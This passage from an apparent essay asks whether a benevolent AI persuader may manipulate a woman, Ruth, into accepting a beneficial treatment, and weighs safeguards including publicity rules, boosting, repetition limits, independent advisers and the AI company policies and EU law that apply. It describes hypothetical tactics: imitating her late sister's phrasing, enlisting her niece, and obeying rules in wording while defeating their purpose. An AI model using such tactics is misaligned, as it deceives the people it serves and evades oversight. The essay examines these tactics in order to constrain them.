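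If the benefit can outweigh the wrong of manipulation, a larger benefit should outweigh it more easily. But only the benefit that manipulation adds beyond the best honest method counts. If honest outreach would reduce refusals from 80 to 20 percent of households, the case for lying can rest only on the benefit to the remaining 20 percent.

A superhuman persuader should be exceptionally good at honest explanation, which weakens its case for manipulation. Suppose 100 people refuse the treatment, 70 because of a mistake and 30 for settled reasons. A human doctor explains the facts and changes the minds of 35 of the mistaken people. Manipulating the remaining 65 would give 35 people something they would have wanted had they understood it, but would override the settled refusals of the other 30. The persuader corrects 68 of the 70 mistakes by explaining, so manipulating the remaining 32 people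 would help only 2 in this way and still override 30 settled refusals. Manipulation would then be justified only if helping one mistaken person justified overriding fifteen settled refusals.

Making the treatment more valuable doesn't change those numbers. If it added fifty healthy years instead of fifteen, the 2 mistaken people would lose more by missing it, but 30 of the 32 would still have settled reasons to refuse. Those 30 would also gain fifty years by accepting, but they dispute that years are the right measure of what is good for them.

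Trying harder to persuade someone is justified when their choice puts other people at risk, as when parents refuse vaccines for their children. The babies in Homa Bay had no say in whether their parents took the cash, and the people near Tonya's bomb haven't agreed to die for her cause. Such cases may also justify tactics that would be wrong with Ruth, whose refusal puts nobody else at risk.

Urgency also matters. Irving may have an hour to find the bomb, while the persuader has years to explain the treatment to Ruth. The persuader would have the strongest case for tricking her if she were about to lose her last chance at the treatment because of a simple mistake and wouldn't listen to the correction. Even then, it should be very confident that she is mistaken, and it should tell her afterwards what it did.

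A policy of manipulating people whenever the stakes are high would also affect people who were never manipulated. If Ruth knew about the policy, she would have most reason to doubt the persuader when it said something was extremely important. She might then ignore an accurate warning, and families like those in Homa Bay would be right to suspect that the giver was hiding something about a very generous offer.

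## Rules that could keep the influence respectful

If the persuader may trick people whenever it judges the stakes high enough, Ruth has to trust its judgement in the cases where she disagrees with it. Fixed rules would protect her better. But most of the proposals come from people who had human persuaders in mind, and few humans are skilled enough to follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. The persuader is skilled enough, and it could do this without meaning to. If its makers keep whichever version gets the most people to accept within the rules, they will tend to select for tactics the rules don't forbid.

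### Influence one would defend in public

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people should choose principles of justice on the understanding that everyone will know what the principles are. Thaler and Sunstein turned this into a rule for nudging in their 2008 book. Under their publicity principle, a government may not adopt a policy it could not or would not defend openly to its citizens. They use it to reject subliminal advertising, even for good causes, because people can't monitor an influence they can't see.

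The rule would stop the persuader from using the late sister's expressions in its letters, since it could hardly explain the trick to Ruth and keep using it. Defaults are more likely to keep working after they are disclosed. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life care, with one answer already selected, and found that the default still influenced people who knew about it. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues reported a similar result in 2018 for donations to climate protection. People may resist a disclosed default more when the decision is real and concerns their own bodies.

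Given these results, the health service loses little by telling Ruth that it booked her appointment because it recommends the treatment. But if disclosure barely changes what people do, it also gives people like Ruth little power to resist.

The principle also assumes that bad methods are hard to defend. A persuader that can convince nearly anyone could probably convince the public that a bad method is fine, so its willingness to defend a method is weak evidence that the method is acceptable. A better rule would require the persuader to publish its methods and let other people debate them without its help.

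Publication works less well when every letter is different. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) points out that people can criticise a warning label together only because they have all seen it. If everyone gets a different nudge, all they share may be a general notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which Koralus thinks would be about as useless as a cookie banner. If the persuader published all 10,000 of its letters, a committee that spent five minutes on each would need more than 800 hours, and members who had never met the sister would see nothing suspicious in her expressions.

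Sending everyone the same letter about the treatment avoids this, but the letter might have little effect on the people it is meant to help. Koralus cites research on warning labels for sugary drinks, which have little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people who didn't need the labels and dislike them. This drawback seems tolerable if the persuader can still answer any questions Ruth asks.

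### Teaching people to decide better

In 2017 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff described an alternative to nudging, which they call boosting. A nudge changes the setting in which a person chooses, while a boost improves a skill that the person can use elsewhere, so its effect should outlast the lesson. Because people have to cooperate in learning the skill, it is difficult to boost them in secret.

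One such skill is turning percentages into numbers of people. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 people of Ruth's age will develop a certain disease within ten years. A test flags 45 of those 50, but also 95 of the other 950. The persuader could alarm Ruth by telling her, truthfully, that the test detects 90 percent of cases and that hers came back positive. If she has learned to turn the percentages into numbers of people, she will see that only 45 of the 140 people with a positive result, or 32 percent, will get the disease.

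Koralus gives another reason to value such skills. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could accept whatever pension their employer provided without thinking about it. After reforms moved more of the planning to individuals, the same habit served them badly. A default that suits people today may still leave them less able to cope when circumstances change.

A persuader could follow a rule that favours boosting and still steer people toward accepting, by choosing which skills to teach to whom. It could teach people who overestimate side effects how to read risks, but not teach people who overestimate their chance of dementia. Each lesson would be accurate and useful for life, yet nearly all of them would lead people to accept. An outside body could prevent this by setting one course for everybody.

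Even a fair course wouldn't make Ruth the persuader's equal, just as chess lessons wouldn't let her beat a chess computer. Skills help mostly against particular tricks, so a persuader that knows what she has learned can use a different one.

### Asking questions instead of steering

Koralus wants AI to help people inquire. People may be unable to cope with all the decisions that modern life demands without help, but with the wrong kind of help they may drift into what Koralus, citing McCord, calls "autocomplete for life".

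The right kind of help works like a philosophy lesson. A student believes that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at a watch justifies a belief about the time. The teacher asks about someone who looks at a broken watch that happens to show the right time. Most students decide that this person doesn't know the time, and revise their view of knowledge. The new view is the student's own because it follows from their answer to the teacher's question.

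Koralus thinks reasoning aims at "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which someone's judgement would stay the same whichever of an appropriate range of questions they considered. Ruth's refusal would be in equilibrium if she would still refuse after considering who would care for her if she fell ill, or why she accepts other medicines. This is close to a settled refusal, but the test is whether her judgement would change in response to questions, rather than whether she has had time to think. People don't have to seek out these questions. Someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether even better company is available at another table, and Ruth needn't spend a month examining herself before she declines.

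Koralus acknowledges that questions can manipulate people too. In one example, a food delivery app asks a hurried customer, who would normally order fish and vegetables, whether they have seen today's most popular dish. The customer orders it for fear of missing out, a reason they would reject with a little thought. Similarly, the persuader could steer Ruth without asserting anything by asking her ten questions about illness and none about independence.

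Koralus answers that the system must itself be seeking the truth, as a good tutor does. A tutor's own view guides which questions they ask, but they don't try to convince the student of it, and the two may still disagree at the end. Beginners often can't tell what their tutor believes. This suggests testing the persuader by showing its questions to strangers and asking them to guess its preferred answer. If they usually guess correctly, it is probably steering. If they can't, it may be asking fairly, or it may have found questions that seem neutral to strangers but still steer Ruth.

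Somebody also has to decide which questions are appropriate. Koralus would draw them from communities of people who seek the truth about a subject, and let each user choose which communities to join. Ruth could then get questions from both her congregation and her doctors. But after ten years with her, a persuader may already have influenced whose questions she finds interesting.

### Limits on repetition, speed and length

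A stricter rule would let the persuader make its case once. After Ruth refuses, it could raise the treatment again only if she asks or new evidence appears. This would end the weekly calls and remove most of the chances to catch her on an unusual day. If she has a 5 percent chance of accepting each time, one request a year for thirty years would give about a 79 percent chance that she accepts at least once. With six requests over the same period, each prompted by new evidence, the chance would be about 26 percent.

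Yet scientists publish research on any widely used treatment almost constantly, so the persuader would rarely lack new evidence. It could also withhold three facts from the first conversation and use each one to justify another conversation. Someone else therefore has to decide whether the evidence is really new and whether it bears on Ruth's reason for refusing. A trial that finds fewer side effects does not justify writing to a person who objects to dependence. The same rule should also require the persuader to tell people who accepted the treatment about new evidence against it.

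The persuader could also arrange for Ruth to ask. While booking her train tickets, it might mention that a neighbour has just run a marathon at eighty-one and wait for her to wonder how, or it might get her niece to bring up the subject. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a new rule for OpenAI's models against getting round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. That rule would cover using the niece, but it is harder to apply to the remark about the marathon, because the remark is also ordinary local news.

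Limiting the persuader to human speed and length would make it harder to overwhelm Ruth with claims she can't check. In the experiments with champion debaters, such limits removed the AI's lead over the debaters who had been coached. But the persuader could easily get around a limit on each conversation, since three conversations with 12 claims each contain almost as many claims as one with 37. A limit on each message wouldn't stop it from drafting thousands of messages and sending the 54 words most likely to work. The limit should cover everything it sends unprompted over a month or a year, but not information Ruth requests.

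An AI that persuades slowly can still be dangerous if nobody reads what it writes. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note that a conversation lets an AI adjust its tactics to each reply, and that a long series of conversations lets it influence someone in steps too small to notice. They add that humans don't review the vast number of exchanges between people and AI.

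### An adviser who works for Ruth

Ruth could take the persuader's arguments to an independent adviser. The adviser only has to point out a missing fact or a misleading comparison, so it doesn't have to be as persuasive as the persuader. Koralus considers it crucial whose agent an AI is. A health agency may put a gruesome warning on a product, but few people would pay for a personal assistant that kept showing them such warnings when they disliked them. An assistant that Ruth hires has less reason to steer her than one the health service provides.

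The persuader could obey the rule and still win over the adviser. A human doctor is probably as easy to persuade as Ruth, and an AI adviser might rely on studies the persuader selected. Koralus notes that companies already pay to influence what ChatGPT recommends, and that AI systems trained on the same data may share weaknesses.

Suppose each adviser misses a misleading omission 20 percent of the time. If two advisers make mistakes independently, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. If they are copies of the same model, both could still miss it close to 20 percent of the time, in which case the second adds little. Using different kinds of advisers should help, as should having each form an opinion before hearing the persuader's case. Ruth should also be able to choose her adviser without the persuader recommending one.

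### Agreeing on the methods beforehand

Requiring Ruth's consent to the treatment protects her much less if she doesn't know how the persuader gets her to agree. The persuader could therefore ask her in advance how she wants to be persuaded. People sometimes want pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues mention the demand for persuasive techniques in weight management and educational coaching. They also describe a fitness coach who combines sound evidence about health with body shaming. A client who hired the coach to push her may have agreed to hear the evidence without ever imagining the shaming.

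Ruth might tell the persuader to correct her if she has a fact wrong and to remind her of appointments she has made, but never to ring after six. She wouldn't think to forbid imitations of her sister, so the agreement should list the methods she permits and forbid all others.

A persuader could undermine this by writing the form itself, asking Ruth to sign when she is feeling grateful, or coming back every month to request one more permission. To make these tactics harder, changes that restrict the persuader could take effect immediately, while changes that give it more freedom could take effect after two weeks, unless Ruth changes her mind in the meantime. The persuader should have to ask Ruth before using a method, even if it can predict that she would agree.

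### Leaving the offer unmade

All of these rules assume that the persuader makes the offer. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a benevolent superintelligence might do better not to offer people certain things at all. He starts from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, set in a society where superintelligent machines will give people almost anything they ask for, including changes to their own brains. The law forbids no peaceful activity, so an adult can destroy his own memory or judgement in one rash moment, and nobody may cure him by force.

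Yudkowsky thinks the machines' helpfulness is the flaw in this otherwise attractive world. If people had to learn neuroscience before they could alter their brains, they might know better by the time they could do it. The more dangerous an act is, the less help people should get with it. It may be hard to justify stopping someone from using a power she developed herself, but a superintelligence can decline to give her that power before she is ready. Yudkowsky calls powers offered too early "devil's offers".

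Yudkowsky once believed that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people many options and do as they asked. He later attributed the appeal of this view to how easily he could persuade others of it. People find the future less frightening when they imagine controlling it, much as some feel safer driving than flying, although flying is safer. But experiments on judgement suggest that human choice is fragile and that people misjudge their own flaws. Yudkowsky avoided following that thought to its conclusion, mainly because he feared having to defend paternalism to others.

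The argument doesn't seem to apply to a safe treatment. If Ruth rashly accepts, she gets one injection and can stop, but she could lose more by rashly refusing. If the persuader withheld the treatment from all 10,000 people to avoid bothering the 300 who would decline, the other 9,700 would lose about 145,500 healthy years in total.

Part of it does apply, though. Yudkowsky objects to a world where people must stay stern and resistant all their lives because one weak moment can undo them. Even a safe good could put Ruth in that position if the persuader kept asking and treated one yes as final. The persuader can avoid this by asking her less often, without hiding the treatment from everyone else.

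A good that is safe for each person can also be risky for a society. If everyone relies on a treatment that only the persuader can make, nobody can safely oppose it. Yudkowsky's preference for powers that people develop themselves suggests teaching human doctors to make the treatment. This would also partly meet Ruth's wish not to depend on the persuader, without requiring her to give it up.

The claim that human choice is fragile could justify overriding a refusal as well as withholding an offer, since people who can't be relied on to accept wisely may not refuse wisely either. Yudkowsky asks whether it is wise to second-guess a kindly superintelligence about who should decide. But someone could accept his case for withholding the offer from Ruth and still object to treating her after she refused. Withholding the offer leaves her with the life she already had, while treating her would override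 a decision about her own body.

### What companies and the law require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, includes rules on how its AI model Claude may influence people. Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass people's rational agency, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should suspect that something has gone wrong. This test resembles the publicity principle.

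The mention of psychological weaknesses matters a great deal, because hardly any influence literally bypasses rational agency. Ruth reads and considers every letter, but the sister's expressions still exploit a weakness. The rule also makes no exception for manipulation that benefits Ruth.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It thinks clear rules make the most sense when errors are very costly, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the AI. The second condition probably applies to a persuader deciding whether Ruth's case justifies an exception, because its confidence in the treatment would tempt it to make one.

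The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, told models to avoid steering users with an agenda, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. It is debatable whether Ruth's own health counts as an agenda. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

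According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could later regret an angry email, and help the user think it over. But it mustn't treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Under this rule, Ruth's persuader could ask whether she might regret refusing, but it couldn't act on an estimate of her volition as if she had said yes.

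The Model Spec has gaps too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of its rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. A health service that built its persuader on an OpenAI model might be able to switch some of them off. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the document. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. One such case is a kind persuader facing a refusal that does no harm but gives up a substantial benefit.

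European law protects Ruth less than either company's rules would. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system only if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- These techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
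- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes "significant harm" to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

(The 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote already had the harm condition, with "likely" instead of "reasonably likely".)

The letters in the sister's style arguably meet the first three conditions but probably not the fourth, because Ruth gains fifteen healthy years. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban support this reading with the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people adopt healthier habits, such as quitting smoking. The Commission doesn't consider the chatbot likely to cause significant harm, even if quitting is unpleasant for a while.

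Now suppose Ruth was about to accept, and her congregation's chatbot used the same expressions to make her refuse. She would lose fifteen years she would otherwise have had, and a court could well call that significant harm. So the law might ban the trick when it makes her refuse but allow it when it makes her accept. Ruth might have a case against the persuader if the treatment led her to lose her faith or her friends, since serious psychological harm can count too. Other laws, such as those on medical consent, might also help her. But the ban largely leaves out what El-Sayed and colleagues call process harm, the damage that manipulation does to someone's decision-making whatever the result.

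Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, leaves a similar gap in its principles for AI products that give financial guidance. Its main rule against exploiting people's biases covers influence that benefits the company or third parties. A product that frightened customers into saving more for retirement might comply if the company earned nothing from it.

### Ruth's case under the strictest rules

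Suppose an independent office enforces the strictest version of these rules. Ruth's first letter is the same as her neighbours'. It gives her expected healthy years with and without the treatment and explains who pays for it. It also says the persuader recommends the treatment and hopes she will have it every year. The letter includes a page by someone who declined, explaining why. It asks her to answer yes, no or "I'd like more time", and nobody has booked her an appointment.

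Ruth answers no. The persuader may then ask her once whether she would like to give a reason or talk about it. If she ignores the question, the persuader must drop the matter. Suppose she agrees to talk and chooses a Tuesday morning. She lets the persuader correct her facts and ask her questions, but not tell her stories about patients.

On the Tuesday, the persuader speaks at human speed and finds that she has misread a sentence about side effects. It corrects her, and an adviser she chose confirms the correction. She still refuses, because she doesn't want to depend on the persuader. It asks how she feels about the medicines she already gets through it and what would make her feel less dependent. It doesn't ask for her decision that day. A week later the office writes to ask for her answer, and she says no again.

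Her prescriptions and train tickets continue as before. Even if the persuader predicts that a certain letter, sent next March, would get her to accept, it is not allowed to send it.

Four years later, doctors at the local hospital learn to make the treatment without the persuader. Ruth had refused because she didn't want to depend on it, so the office tells her about the change in a two-sentence letter, on a date it fixed in advance for everyone who gave that reason. The letter could change her mind if dependence was her only objection.

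Ruth writes back that she has thought about it and come to like the idea of an ordinary old age. She asks the office not to contact her about the treatment again, even if there is new evidence. Some people who make this request would have accepted the treatment after one more letter and been glad of it, so they will lose years of health if the office honours their request. The office honours Ruth's request anyway, and tells her that the treatment will still be free if she ever asks for it.
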